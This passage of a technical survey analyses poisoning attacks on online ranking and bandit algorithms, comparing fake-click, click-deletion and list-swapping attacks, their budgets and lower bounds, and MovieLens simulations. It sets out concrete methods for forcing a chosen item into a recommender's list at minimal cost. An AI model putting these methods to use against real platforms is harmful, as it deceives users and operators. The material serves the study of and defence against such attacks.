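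But attackers have to act early. With genuine sessions only, TopRank records that film 1 is better than film 10 after about 800 rounds on average. It then stops comparing them, so no number of fake clicks can lift film 10 above film 1. The rule that makes a capture permanent therefore also protects a ranker that has already learned from honest users. An attacker can still overturn a UCB ranker's records at that stage, but the number of fake clicks needed is proportional to the size of its history.

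### Changing the list instead of the clicks

Wang and colleagues also describe list poisoning, an attack that changes the list the user sees without altering any clicks. The attacker replaces some of the items the algorithm chose before the list reaches the user. The user responds to the altered list, and the algorithm credits the response to the items it had originally chosen.

The attacker must add 2K − 1 auxiliary items to the platform's candidates before the algorithm starts, all less attractive than every genuine item. K − 1 of them are companions for the target, and the other K are replacements, which must be less attractive than the companions. The attacker has to know this order but not the actual click rates. Whenever the algorithm lists an item other than the target or a companion, the attacker shows the user a replacement in its place.

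The feedback now makes every item outside the protected list look worse than the worst companion. The protected list becomes the best list available, with the target as its most attractive item, so an algorithm that learns well will settle on it. The attacker doesn't need to know the click model, because real users produce all the clicks and the feedback therefore always fits the model.

Theorem 1 states this for any "no-regret ranker", which Wang and colleagues define as one that shows the single best list in T − o(T) rounds. The cost in swapped items is at most

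$$\frac{K\,R(T)}{\Delta_{\min}},$$

where $R(T)$ is the algorithm's regret in the altered problem and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest expected loss from listing an item outside the protected set. One detail needs care. The replacement depends on the place, so a suppressed item's apparent attractiveness changes with its position, while regret guarantees such as that of PBM-UCB assume that it is fixed. An attacker can avoid the problem by using replacements that nobody ever clicks.

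CascadeUCB1 doesn't meet the definition, because under the cascade model every order of the best K items earns the same clicks. Theorem 2 covers it separately. Write $w_x$ for the target's attraction probability, $\eta_k$ for that of companion $k$, and $\eta_K$ for that of the best replacement. The expected number of rounds with the target in first place is then at least

$$T-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{3+81\log T}{(w_x-\eta_k)^2}-(L+K-1)\,\frac{3+81\log T}{(w_x-\eta_K)^2}.$$

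With film 4 as the target and auxiliary items that almost nobody clicks, the bound allows about 955,000 rounds without film 4 in first place, so it guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about a million rounds. The constant 81 is large partly because this version of CascadeUCB1 has an exploration parameter of 9, six times the value Kveton and colleagues chose.

The cost bound for this case mistakenly divides the regret by a quantity that includes the gap between the best companion and the best replacement. The algebra leads instead to the gap between the worst companion and the best replacement, which is always small because every auxiliary item must be less attractive than the platform's weakest item. If that gap is 0.05, CascadeUCB1 with α = 1.5 gives each of the 12 items outside the protected list about 7,900 looks over 500,000 rounds. The attacker would have to make about 94,000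 swaps, many times the number of clicks that the attacks on BatchRank and TopRank falsify.

Wang and colleagues suggest that malware in a browser extension could carry out the swaps. But an extension changes the page only for people who have installed it, and the theorems assume the attacker can alter every user's list.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the algorithm

List poisoning doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, and some attacks on clicks have the same property. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, consider a single place and rewards that can take any value. Their attacker keeps its own averages $\hat w$ of the genuine rewards. Each time the algorithm shows a rival $a$ of the target $x$, the attacker subtracts

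$$\big[\hat w_a-\hat w_x+\beta(N_a)+\beta(N_x)\big]_+$$

from the reward, where β is the allowance for luck that Jun and colleagues also use. This is a cautious estimate of how much better the rival is, so the rival ends up looking slightly worse than the target. The attacker never calculates an index and doesn't need to know whether the algorithm has one.

According to their Theorem 4, this attack succeeds against any algorithm with O(log T) regret, and the total change is at most

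$$O\Big(\sum_{a\ne x}\big([w_a-w_x]_++4\beta(1)\big)\log T\Big).$$

The logarithm in this bound is doubtful. A regret of order log T limits the number of rival showings to order log T only if each showing loses a fixed amount. Here each showing loses only the allowance β, which shrinks as the averages become more accurate. UCB's uncertainty bonus shrinks at nearly the same rate, and the index formula implies that a rival's showings eventually grow roughly like $T^{0.56}$. The attack still captures almost all rounds, but its budget isn't logarithmic. In simulations by Liu and Shroff, their attack on UCB needed much more manipulation than the tailored attack by Jun and colleagues. Subtracting a fixed extra margin, as Jun and colleagues do, would make the budget logarithmic.

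Zuo and colleagues adapted the idea to clicks and lists in their Algorithm 5. The attacker again protects the target and K − 1 random companions. When a user clicks an unprotected item $a$, the attacker deletes the click with probability

$$\max_{b}\frac{\big[\hat w_a+\beta(N_a)-\hat w_b+\beta(N_b)\big]_+}{\hat w_a+\beta(N_a)},$$

where $b$ runs over the protected items. Random deletion gets around the problem that a click can't be reduced by a fraction. Their Theorem 4 covers any algorithm that shows suboptimal items in at most O(log T) rounds. It says that such an algorithm lists the target in at least T − O(log T) rounds in expectation, at a cost of

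$$O\Big(\sum_{a<L}\big(\Delta_a+4\beta(1)\big)\log T\Big),$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between item $a$ and the target. For ten items and δ = 0.1, 4β(1) is 6.8, although the attacker can delete at most one click per showing. Zuo and colleagues conclude from this term that the general attack costs more than their tailored ones, but it mostly reflects a loose bound.

The vanishing margin is a bigger problem here because the deletion rule shrinks it further. With a single place and film 4 as the target, film 1's reported click rate settles just below film 4's, and the difference is always smaller than UCB's bonus for film 1. By the index formula, UCB with α = 2.25 would keep showing film 1 a few percent as often as film 4 indefinitely, so both the rounds without film 4 and the deleted clicks would grow linearly. A fixed margin would solve this too, if genuine users click the target at a rate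 above that margin.

Algorithm 5 also requires the attacker to know something about the users, namely which click patterns the click model allows. As printed, it only deletes clicks, so under the cascade model it would also need the click-moving step from the cascade attack.

### How the budget follows the learner's regret

All the algorithm-agnostic attacks rely on the regret calculation that Jun and colleagues made for an attacker who knows every click rate. If every round without the target loses at least ρ expected clicks in the altered problem, an algorithm with regret $R(T)$ leaves out the target in at most $R(T)/\rho$ rounds, and the budget is at most a multiple of $R(T)/\rho$. The budget is therefore logarithmic against an algorithm with logarithmic regret, and it should grow like √T against one whose regret grows like √T.

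This is an upper limit, and an attacker who knows the algorithm may need fewer fake clicks. TopRank's regret bound grows as the gaps between items shrink, but attack-then-quit needs the same 33 clicks however small the gaps are.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, provide a test of the √T prediction for a single place. An adversarial bandit algorithm doesn't assume fixed click rates. It receives losses between 0 and 1 that may change arbitrarily from round to round, and its regret is measured against the best single item in hindsight. The standard example, Exp3, chooses items at random and lowers an item's probability after each loss, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η. Its regret grows like √T. Ma and Zhou consider any algorithm whose regret is $O(T^\alpha)$ with α between ½ and 1. (Here α is a growth rate, not the exploration parameter of a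 UCB index.)

Their attacker reports the maximum loss of 1 for every rival and leaves the target's loss unchanged. If the target's loss is at most 1 − ρ in every round, the algorithm chooses the target in at least $T-MT^\alpha/\rho$ rounds on average, and the total change to the losses is at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$, where M depends on the algorithm. Clicks don't meet this condition, because every round without a click has a loss of 1. But if users click the target independently at a fixed rate, the same argument works on average with that click rate as ρ.

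If the target has the maximum loss in every round, the attacker also has to lower the target's loss. Ma and Zhou lower it by a small amount that shrinks over time. The best choice of that amount gives a total change of $O(T^{(1+\alpha)/2})$, or $T^{3/4}$ for Exp3. They simulated both cases with two items, and the rival item always had a loss of 0.

| Rounds | Target loss 0.5: target's share of rounds | Target loss 0.5: total change | Target loss 1: total change |
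|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 2,840 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 18,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 114,000 |

Between 1,000 and a million rounds, the total change for the easier target grows 78-fold. Growth proportional to √T would be 32-fold, and logarithmic growth would only double it. Each tenfold increase in rounds multiplies the total change by 4.7 at first and by 4.0 later, approaching the 3.2 that √T growth predicts. The result roughly fits that prediction and is clearly not logarithmic.

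Ma and Zhou also ran the attack on ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to tolerate a preset amount of falsified feedback. A larger preset makes ExpRb harder to attack but slower to learn. With presets of $T^{0.5}$, $T^{0.7}$ and $T^{0.9}$, the attack on the easier target used a budget of 17,300, 103,000 and 368,000 over a million rounds, and the target's share fell from 98.3% to 89.7% and 63.2%.

Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. It starts from a property of Exp3. If $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability of choosing item $a$ in round $t$ and $\ell_t(a)$ is its reported loss, then the expected number of times that Exp3 chooses $a$ is at least

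$$T\pi_1(a)-\eta T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)\big].$$

If a rival's genuine loss is always zero, the sum is the expected loss the attacker has added to that rival. To reduce the rival's share of the rounds to almost nothing, the attacker must raise the sum to about $\pi_1(a)/\eta$. With two items, equal starting probabilities and η = $T^{-\alpha}$, this is $T^\alpha/2$, or 500 for a million rounds and α = ½.

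By Theorem 5.2, an attacker whose method works on every algorithm with $O(T^\alpha)$ regret needs a budget of $\Omega(T^\alpha)$ against at least one of them, because this slow version of Exp3 is among them. The upper and lower bounds therefore match for targets whose loss is bounded away from the maximum. For the harder targets, the lower bound is $T^\alpha$ and the upper bound is $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms with logarithmic regret, and it doesn't rule out an attack with a smaller budget on a particular fast learner.

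### Rankers built for stable and changing click rates

Chen, Zhao and Li (2022), in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits under the Position-Based Model*, designed a ranking algorithm that learns quickly when click rates are stable and still copes when they change. Like Exp3, it chooses at random, but it keeps a probability for each item in each place. Its regret is O(log T) if the click rates are fixed and O(K√(LT)) if they can change arbitrarily. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret in the second setting.

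The regret calculation suggests that this flexibility gives little protection. An attacker who deletes every click on unprotected items gives them a click rate of zero. If genuine users' tastes are stable, the altered problem is stable too, so the algorithm learns it with logarithmic regret and the attacker's budget is logarithmic. The weaker guarantee applies only if genuine tastes keep changing, and the budget can then grow like √T.

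For a single ranking problem, these growth rates become restrictive only over very long horizons. With ten films and three places, the explicit bound behind K√(LT) is about 40,000 lost clicks over 500,000 rounds. If the attacker protects films 1, 2 and 4, and users look at the places with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, each round that includes a rival loses at least 0.106 clicks. The bound therefore allows rivals in about 380,000 of the 500,000 rounds. If tastes are stable, the bound limits rivals to 5% of rounds only when the horizon exceeds about 115 million rounds.

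## Can an attacker succeed with fewer than log T false events?

Against fast learners, the click attacks in the previous sections all use a number of false events proportional to log T. Whether an attacker could succeed with fewer depends on how much a single false event can change the reward. If rewards can take any value, altering one reward per rival is enough to capture a UCB algorithm, and the total change grows only like √log T. If rewards are clicks, the attacker needs at least a fixed multiple of log T false events. The two results come from different papers and are compatible because they make different assumptions about rewards.

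### One very low reward per rival

Shiliang Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, studied a single place and rewards with no lower limit. (Jinhang Zuo, first author of the work by Zuo and colleagues, is a different researcher.) UCB begins by showing each item once. A rival's index is then its average reward plus a bonus of 3σ√log t, where σ is the noise level of the rewards. An attacker who knows T lowers this one reward until the rival's average is more than 3σ√log T below the target's, plus a small margin for chance. The rival's bonus can't make up the difference before round T, so the algorithm never shows the rival again.

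With σ = 1, the margin is 10.9 for 500,000 rounds and 15.8 for a trillion. The attacker alters one reward per rival for any horizon T, and only the size of those rewards depends on T.

The attack is cheap because it comes so early. Suppose the algorithm has shown rival $a$ a total of N times. To keep it out until T, the attacker has to bring its average $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N}$ below the target's, which takes a total change of about

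$$N\,(w_a-w_x)+3\sigma\sqrt{N\log T}.$$

If the rival is better than the target, both terms grow with N, so the cheapest choice is N = 1.

Jun and colleagues had already reached this order in 2018 by suggesting a margin that grows with T. A margin proportional to σ√log T limits each rival to a constant number of showings, so the total change is about Lσ√log T, and the part that depends on the gaps between the items doesn't grow with T. The attacker has to know T to choose the margin, and Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could do as well.

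Shiliang Zuo showed that this is almost possible if the attacker increases the margin each time a rival is shown, setting it to $3\sigma\cdot1.1^n$ after the n-th showing. By the index formula, the rival can be shown again only when log t is greater than $n\cdot1.1^{2n}$, which happens at about round 430,000 after five showings and about round 150 million after six. The number of showings therefore grows like log log T, and the total change is still about √log T, apart from factors of log log T.

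The matching lower bound uses the same formula. Consider the last round in which the algorithm shows the target. The rival's index must be lower than the target's at that point, and the attacker can't have done this for less than the formula gives at N = 1. A later version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), states the result for two items with normally distributed rewards and a gap of Δ between them. If T is large enough and the attacker spends less than

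$$\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}-1,$$

then with probability 0.9 UCB shows the better item in more than T/26 rounds, so the attack fails. The constant 0.22 is about 14 times smaller than the 3 in the attack. With σ = 1 and a very small gap, the expression is positive only beyond about 940 million rounds. The theorem therefore settles how the cost grows but says little about its size at ordinary horizons.

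The same paper proves a lower bound of the same order for Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each item around its average and shows the highest-scoring item.

### Random exploration keeps the cost at log T

A huge false reward is less useful against ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually shows the item with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. In round t, the standard version picks any given item at random with probability c/t, for some constant c, so over T rounds each item gets about c log T random showings, however bad its record is.

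The attacker therefore can't keep N at 1. By the end of the run, the rival has about c log T showings, and its average reward over all of them has to be below the target's. To achieve this, the attacker must lower the rival's rewards by about cΔ log T in total. A single false reward at the start would have to be lowered by this much too, because the genuine rewards that follow would dilute it.

Shiliang Zuo proved that an attack on ε-greedy with two items fails if it changes the rewards by no more than cΔ log T/6 in total: with probability 0.8, the algorithm still shows the better item in more than a quarter of the rounds. The attack on ε-greedy by Jun and colleagues requires a total change of the same order, so it is close to the best possible. The theorem assumes normally distributed rewards, but the number of random showings doesn't depend on the rewards, so the same reasoning should hold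 for clicks.

### Why one false click can't bury an item

Click averages lie between 0 and 1. In Jun and colleagues' UCB, which uses an exploration parameter of 2.25 for clicks, an item shown once has a bonus of 5.4 at round 500,000. That bonus exceeds any average the target can have, so the algorithm will show the item again long before then, whatever the attacker reports.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a lower bound in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a UCB algorithm with the bonus $\sqrt{8\log t/N}$. They prove that once t is large enough for $t/(\log t)^2\ge 36L^2$, the algorithm has shown every item at least log(t/2) times by round t. This holds for every possible sequence of rewards, including one an attacker chooses.

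The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some item has had fewer than log(t/2) showings by round t. From round t/2 onwards its bonus has been above √8, or 2.83, so its index has been above 2.83 even if nobody ever clicked it.
2. Any other item has an average of at most 1. Once it has had slightly more than 8 log t showings, its bonus is below 1 and its index is below 2, so the algorithm prefers the neglected item.
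3. Between rounds t/2 and 3t/4 there must be a long stretch in which the algorithm shows none of the neglected items. The other items can fill only a limited number of rounds before their indices fall below 2, and the stretch is longer than that. The algorithm would have had to show a neglected item during it, which is a contradiction.

For ten items, the condition holds from about round 644,000. By round one million, the lemma guarantees each item 14 showings, but the actual minimum is higher. The algorithm shows an item without clicks again when its bonus exceeds the leading item's index, which is at most about 1, so the item gets about 8 log t showings, or 110 by round one million.

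Theorem 1 of Rangi and colleagues uses the lemma to limit the damage from a small budget. Let $t_0$ be the first round from which the lemma holds, and choose numbers $0<\epsilon<1$ and $q>0$ with $q\epsilon\le\frac12$. If T is greater than both $t_0^{1/(1-q\epsilon)}$ and $\exp(4^q)$, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of at most $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$, then

$$R(T)\le c_1\Big(T^{1-q\epsilon}\max_a\Delta_a+\sum_{a}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}\Big),$$

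where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between item $a$ and the best item, $c_1$ is a constant, and the sum covers all items except the best. The regret is sublinear, so the attack fails.

An attacker with a budget of C can move the average of an item's N observations by at most C/N. After an initial period of about $2T^{1-q\epsilon}$ rounds, the lemma guarantees that N is greater than C. The shift is then smaller than $\sqrt{\log t/N}$, which is about a third of the algorithm's uncertainty bonus. The bonus therefore absorbs the attacker's changes as it would random noise, and the algorithm learns almost normally. The proof assumes the worst case during the initial period, which adds the term $T^{1-q\epsilon}$.

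The guarantee holds only for very large T. For ten items with ε = ½ and q = 1, T must be above 400 billion. At a trillion rounds, the theorem implies that five false clicks are not enough.

The proof supports a stronger claim than the theorem makes. It works for any budget up to (1 − qε) log T, which can be half of log T, or 13 false clicks at a trillion rounds. It therefore rules out a successful attack with a budget such as log T divided by log log T, which the theorem as stated does not. That budget grows more slowly than log T but faster than log T raised to any power below 1.

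Rangi and colleagues also cover an attacker whose budget is limited only on average, and who can therefore attack heavily with a small probability and not at all otherwise. Regret is still sublinear, but the guaranteed bound on the share of lost rounds shrinks only like a small power of 1/log T.

### Deleting every click is the cheapest way to suppress a rival

Rangi and colleagues match this lower bound with an attack that reports a reward of 0 for every item except the target. The attacker can do this without estimating click rates or knowing the algorithm. The attack makes each rival look worse than the target by the target's click rate $w_x$. By the usual regret calculation, an algorithm with logarithmic regret then shows rivals at most $O\big((L-1)\log T/w_x^2\big)$ times, so the attacker changes at most that many rewards.

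Rangi and colleagues concede that their attack may lower rewards more than it needs to, and they offer a gentler version that lowers each rival's reward by about twice its estimated advantage over the target. Against UCB with clicks, however, deleting every click takes fewer deletions. With film 4 as the target, a single place and 100,000 rounds, the attack with a margin of 0.1 needed about 2,700 deletions. Deleting every click on the other nine films reduces the total to about 2,100, because each of those films is shown only about 1,660 times instead of 2,590.

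The formula for the total change shows why. With clicks and an exploration parameter α, it becomes

$$N\,(w_a-w_x)+\sqrt{\alpha N\log T}.$$

The attacker still wants $N$ as small as possible. But a rival's average can't fall below zero, so its bonus alone has to fall below the target's click rate, which takes at least $N=\alpha\log T/w_x^2$ showings. At this $N$, the formula gives exactly $N w_a$, the number of genuine clicks the rival receives. The large margin that Jun and colleagues recommend is therefore the right choice for clicks too, but here it can't exceed $w_x$.

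The √log T and log T results thus come from the same expression. The smallest possible N is 1 if rewards have no lower limit, and proportional to log T if rewards are clicks.

The lower bound of Rangi and colleagues is about UCB, and an attacker could need fewer false events against other fast learners. Kveton and colleagues give a formula for the fewest looks that a consistently good algorithm can give a bad item. For an item that appears to have a click rate of zero, compared with film 4's 0.125, the minimum is 98 looks over 500,000 rounds, while CascadeUCB1 with one place gives such an item about 1,260. An attacker who deletes every click on the other nine films would need about 1,600 deletions against CascadeUCB1 but only about 125 against an algorithm that reached the minimum. An algorithm that explores more than necessary loses clicks in normal operation, but an attacker has to delete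 more clicks to capture it.

### Causing damage is cheaper than placing a chosen item

Rangi and colleagues ask how many false events it takes to cause linear regret, whatever the algorithm ends up showing. Their lower bound also applies to an attacker who wants a particular item shown, because placing an item that isn't the best causes linear regret too. But that aim is harder and can take far more false events.

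The table compares three attack goals for a single ranking position, with 100,000 rounds and α = 2.25. The numbers are estimates from the formula above and leave out the small bonus of the item that ends up being displayed.

| Aim | Films to suppress | Clicks to delete | Clicks the platform loses per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove film 1, whatever replaces it | 1 | about 210 | 0.132 |
| Place film 4 | 9 | about 2,100 | 0.211 |
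| Place film 10 | 9 | about 5,100 | 0.254 |

Removing film 1 takes few false events because the attacker has to suppress only that film, and film 2, which replaces it, is popular enough to keep it out. Placing film 10 takes about 24 times as many false events and does about twice the damage.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues proved a lower bound for the harder aim. If the attacker can only plant false records before the algorithm starts, and the algorithm must show the target in every later round, a successful attack needs at least

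$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{L\log T}{\max(w_x,\;S_T/T)^2}\right)$$

false records, where $S_T=T^{2/3}(L\log T)^{1/3}$. Unlike the bound of Rangi and colleagues, this one grows with the number of items and with the target's unpopularity. For targets that users almost never click, it becomes the $T^{2/3}$ cost described earlier.

The proof starts from the final round, when the algorithm shows the target, so no rival's index can exceed the target's. A rival's average can't fall below the lowest possible reward, so its bonus must be small, which requires a number of records proportional to log T. False clicks on the target help much only if their number is a noticeable fraction of T.

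This bound counts false records rather than deleted clicks. For film 4 and 500,000 rounds, the attacker would need about 17,000 false records, while an observing attacker targeting the same algorithm would need about 2,400 deletions. The observing attacker needs fewer because genuine users already reject the rivals most of the time. In the setting of Zeng, Poon and colleagues, the algorithm never shows the rivals to genuine users, so the attacker must supply every rejection. If the attacker tolerates enough showings of the rivals, genuine users can supply the records that the proof requires, and the bound no longer limits how few false records the attacker needs to suppress the rivals.

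### Lists with more than one place

When the list has only one position (K = 1), the cascade and position-based algorithms are UCB algorithms for clicks. CascadeUCB1 has the usual index with α = 1.5. PBM-UCB divides both the average and the bonus by the probability that a user looks at that position, so it makes the same choices as UCB on raw click rates. Rangi and colleagues' argument applies to both, but with a smaller multiple of log T because the algorithms' bonuses are smaller than the one in the theorem.

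For lists with two or more places, there seems to be no published lower bound in terms of L, K and the looking probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the number of false events their attacks use, based on the algorithm's regret, and Ma and Zhou's lower bound is for one place and slower learners. Jinhang Zuo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had proved a lower bound even for ordinary stochastic bandits, so it was unclear whether their attacks were of the best possible order. They overlooked the results of Shiliang Zuo and of Rangi and colleagues, and cite neither. A later paper by Zeng, Poon and colleagues, which Jinhang Zuo co-wrote, credits Shiliang Zuo with matching lower bounds.

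The index formula gives a rough idea of what a bound for lists would look like. Suppose film 10 is the target, K is 3, and CascadeUCB1 runs for 500,000 rounds with α = 1.5. When the list includes film 10 in a late round, it leaves out at least seven of the nine more popular films, and none of those seven or more has a higher index than film 10. Film 10's index is about 0.091, because a sublinear number of false entries can't move an average over hundreds of thousands of genuine looks. Each excluded film must therefore have about 2,400 looks or more, and keeping it out takes the fewest false events if it has no clicks. If the attacker keeps films 1 and 2 as companions and deletes every click on films 3 to 9, that takes about 1,900 deletions.

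Under the cascade model, the attacker may be able to do better. Deleting a click in first place also adds false rejections of the films below it, so one altered round can create up to K false records. If we number the items by popularity and write x for the target's rank, this lowers the minimum to about

$$\frac{\alpha\log T}{K\,w_x^2}\sum_{a=K}^{x-1}\frac{w_a}{1+w_a}$$

altered rounds. The factor $1+w_a$ appears because a single false record can both remove a click and replace a genuine look. For film 10, again counting its small bonus, the result is about 560 rounds. The cheapest attack is therefore somewhere between about 560 and 1,900 altered rounds, and both numbers grow in proportion to log T. This calculation ignores luck and isn't a proof, but it suggests that a longer list can't lower the cost below the order of log T, although it may reduce the constant by a factor of about K.

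Under the position-based model, a change to one item's feedback doesn't affect the others, so there is no such saving. By the formula for PBM-UCB's bonus, the attacker has to delete at least about

$$\frac{\alpha\log T}{p_1\,w_x^2}\sum_{a=K}^{x-1}w_a$$

clicks. This minimum applies if the algorithm always shows the rivals in first place. If it always shows them in last place, $p_K$ replaces $p_1$. With looking probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the two results differ by a factor of three.

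The minimum number of altered rounds needed to attack TopRank also grows with log T, because TopRank records one item as better than another only when the pair's score reaches a threshold that grows with log T. At 500,000 rounds, that threshold is at least 33. Moving a click from the better item to the target changes the score by two. Genuine clicks favour the better item on average, so unless the attacker is lucky, a false preference takes at least 17 altered rounds.

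## What have tests on real data shown?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all tested their attacks in simulations, with no clicks from real users. The data they describe as real comes from MovieLens, the collection of film ratings behind the running example. The attacks mostly did what the theorems predict.

### How film ratings become clicks

MovieLens users rate films in stars. To turn these ratings into attraction probabilities, researchers choose a cut-off and treat the share of users who rate a film above it as the chance of a click. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a version with about 3,900 films, picked ten arbitrarily and counted ratings of more than three stars. Wang and colleagues counted ratings of three stars or more, after approximating the table of ratings with a small number of underlying factors. Zuo and colleagues took their click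 rates from a larger version, MovieLens 20M, using a method from earlier work on ranking.

The cut-off for counting a rating as a click affects the budget. Including three-star ratings raises click rates, and the length of the blind attack falls with the square of the rate. Ratings also differ from clicks because people click on a film before watching it and rate it afterwards. In the running example, film 10's rate of 0.082 is probably low more because few users rated the film than because its viewers disliked it.

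The simulation then draws clicks from the cascade or position-based model, with rates that stay fixed for the whole run. The algorithm and the attack both assume the same click model. Such a test can show whether an attack works in a run of ordinary length, where the constants in the theorems are often too large to guarantee anything, but not whether users behave as the model predicts. MovieLens is still a common test bed for attacks on learning algorithms. *Learning to Attack* (2026), for example, uses it to test an attack that falsifies the information an algorithm has about each decision without changing the clicks.

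### The blind attack on ten films

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their blind attack with a simple attack-then-quit strategy that had the same budget, and with the observing attacker of Zuo and colleagues. They ran each attack 50 times on the ten films, with three places and 500,000 rounds, and averaged the results. The chosen films were again 4, 7 and 10 for CascadeUCB1 and 8, 9 and 10 for PBM-UCB. The table also gives the regret per round.

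| Attack | CascadeUCB1: budget | CascadeUCB1: regret | Clicks lost per round | PBM-UCB: budget | PBM-UCB: regret | Clicks lost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,233 | 0.004 | – | 2,507 | 0.005 |
| Attack-then-quit | 11,265 | 15,090 | 0.030 | 12,811 | 21,530 | 0.043 |
| Observing attacker | 2,927 | 145,700 | 0.291 | 3,432 | 198,900 | 0.398 |
| Blind attack | 11,265 | 147,300 | 0.295 | 12,811 | 192,200 | 0.384 |

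The blind attack multiplied CascadeUCB1's regret by 66 and PBM-UCB's by 77. As calculated earlier, the platform's clicks fall by about half under the cascade model, from 0.558 to 0.276 per round. Under the position-based model, they fall by 64%, from 0.641 to 0.233.

Attack-then-quit did far less damage with the same number of fake rounds. As explained earlier, it should leave film 4 in the list and let films 1 and 2 return. That list loses only 0.020 clicks per round, or about 9,800 over the rounds after the attack. This is two thirds of the measured regret, and the rest would come from the attack period.

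The reported regrets don't quite match the attraction probabilities. Under the cascade formula, an algorithm that showed films 4, 7 and 10 in all 500,000 rounds would lose 140,700 clicks, yet both successful attacks on CascadeUCB1 have a higher regret. One possible reason is that the simulation drew each simulated user's reactions to all ten films from one real user's ratings. This would make tastes for different films correlated, while the cascade formula assumes they are independent.

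For PBM-UCB the difference goes the other way. Showing films 8, 9 and 10 in every round would lose 204,400 clicks, and the blind attack caused a loss 6% smaller. Better films appear in the list during the attack, but that explains less than one percentage point of the gap. Rivals may have returned before the horizon in some of the 50 runs, which would fit the earlier finding that the reported attack is only about half as long as the theorem requires. Still, the averages clearly show that the attacks captured both algorithms for most of the run.

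The simulation doesn't test whether the budget has to grow like log T. Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculated the 11,265 rounds in advance from their formula and ran the attack only at a horizon of 500,000. The result shows that this many rounds are enough at that horizon, but not that they are all necessary. Ma and Zhou varied the horizon when they attacked slower learners, but only for a single place.

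### Whether 11,265 and 2,927 count the same thing

The observing attacker's budget in the table is about a quarter of the blind attacker's, but the two may be in different units. The blind attacker's 11,265 are fake rounds, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't define the unit of the observing attacker's 2,927. Zuo and colleagues, who designed the observing attack, count altered entries.

A rough calculation supports the second reading, that the reported figures count altered clicks. It assumes that the observing attacker protected the same three films as the blind group. Film 10 cannot reach the margin of 0.1, so the attacker has to delete every click on the seven rivals. Late in the run, film 10's index is about 0.089, and a rival without clicks falls below that after about 2,470 looks. The rivals' click rates add up to 1.096, so the attacker deletes about 2,700 clicks. The same calculation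 for PBM-UCB gives 3,100 to 3,300, against a reported 3,432. Both estimates are slightly low but close to the reported figures.

The blind attack can also be measured in altered entries. Fake users withhold an estimated 3,750 clicks in the first phase and alter roughly 1,100 entries in the second, mostly by adding clicks on the chosen films. The total is about 4,900 entries, or 1.7 times the observing attacker's figure instead of 3.8 times. The group still has to supply all 11,265 sessions, since it can't know which ones would have ended without a click anyway.

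Chattopadhyay and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair because the observing attacker has much more information. That attacker also has to watch the algorithm for the whole run, while the group stops after 2.3% of the rounds.

### Two algorithms without a theorem

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried the cascade attack, with the same phase lengths, on two algorithms that their theorems don't cover. Both algorithms listed the chosen films in a large majority of rounds. They charted how often each film appeared but gave no regret figures.

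The first algorithm, CascadeKL-UCB, comes from the paper that introduced CascadeUCB1. It replaces the square-root bonus with a tighter upper limit based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form, which BatchRank also uses, the limit for an item with N looks and no clicks is

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\log t+3\log\log t}{N}\right).$$

After 3,078 looks, this limit is 0.007 at round 500,000, compared with 0.080 for CascadeUCB1. The rivals' limits are therefore far below film 10's rate of 0.082, and the attack was much longer than necessary. By the same arithmetic, 250 looks per rival would keep the limit below the threshold of 0.08 until the horizon, and the whole attack would take about 950 fake rounds instead of 11,265, ignoring chance variation. Here, the algorithm that learns faster from honest users also takes fewer fake rounds to deceive, as the formula for the minimum number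 of looks suggested earlier.

The second algorithm, TS-Cascade, is a form of Thompson sampling. Because its scores are random, fake users can't calculate its lists in advance, which makes its capture the more informative result. The theorem of Xu and colleagues on mean-based algorithms covers only a single place, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true for lists. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they plan to extend their proofs to both algorithms.

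### Longer lists and more items

Zuo and colleagues tested their observing attacker on 100 MovieLens films with ten places and 100,000 rounds. They compared it with two crude attacks. The first deletes every click except those on the target item, and it failed, as described earlier. The second also spares K − 1 random companions, and it captured the list about as well as the tailored attack. The tailored attack altered 40% fewer entries against PBM-UCB and more than 50% fewer against the cascade algorithm.

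They repeated the comparison on synthetic data, with 16 items, eight places and click rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The savings were 50% for PBM-UCB and about 30% for the cascade algorithm.

These savings seem to conflict with the index formula, which, as shown earlier, implies that deleting every click on a popular rival takes fewer deletions than keeping that rival a small margin below the target. The tailored attack can save deletions on rivals that are much less attractive than every protected item, because it leaves their clicks alone, while the crude attack deletes them unnecessarily. Zuo and colleagues report only totals, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from such rivals. The tailored attack needed fewer deletions in these set-ups but may not in general.

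The simulation results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. With a margin of 0.1, as in the single-place test, the bound for PBM-UCB allows the target to be absent in at least 57,000 of the 100,000 rounds. If users look at the last place less than 75% of the time, the bound exceeds the total number of rounds.

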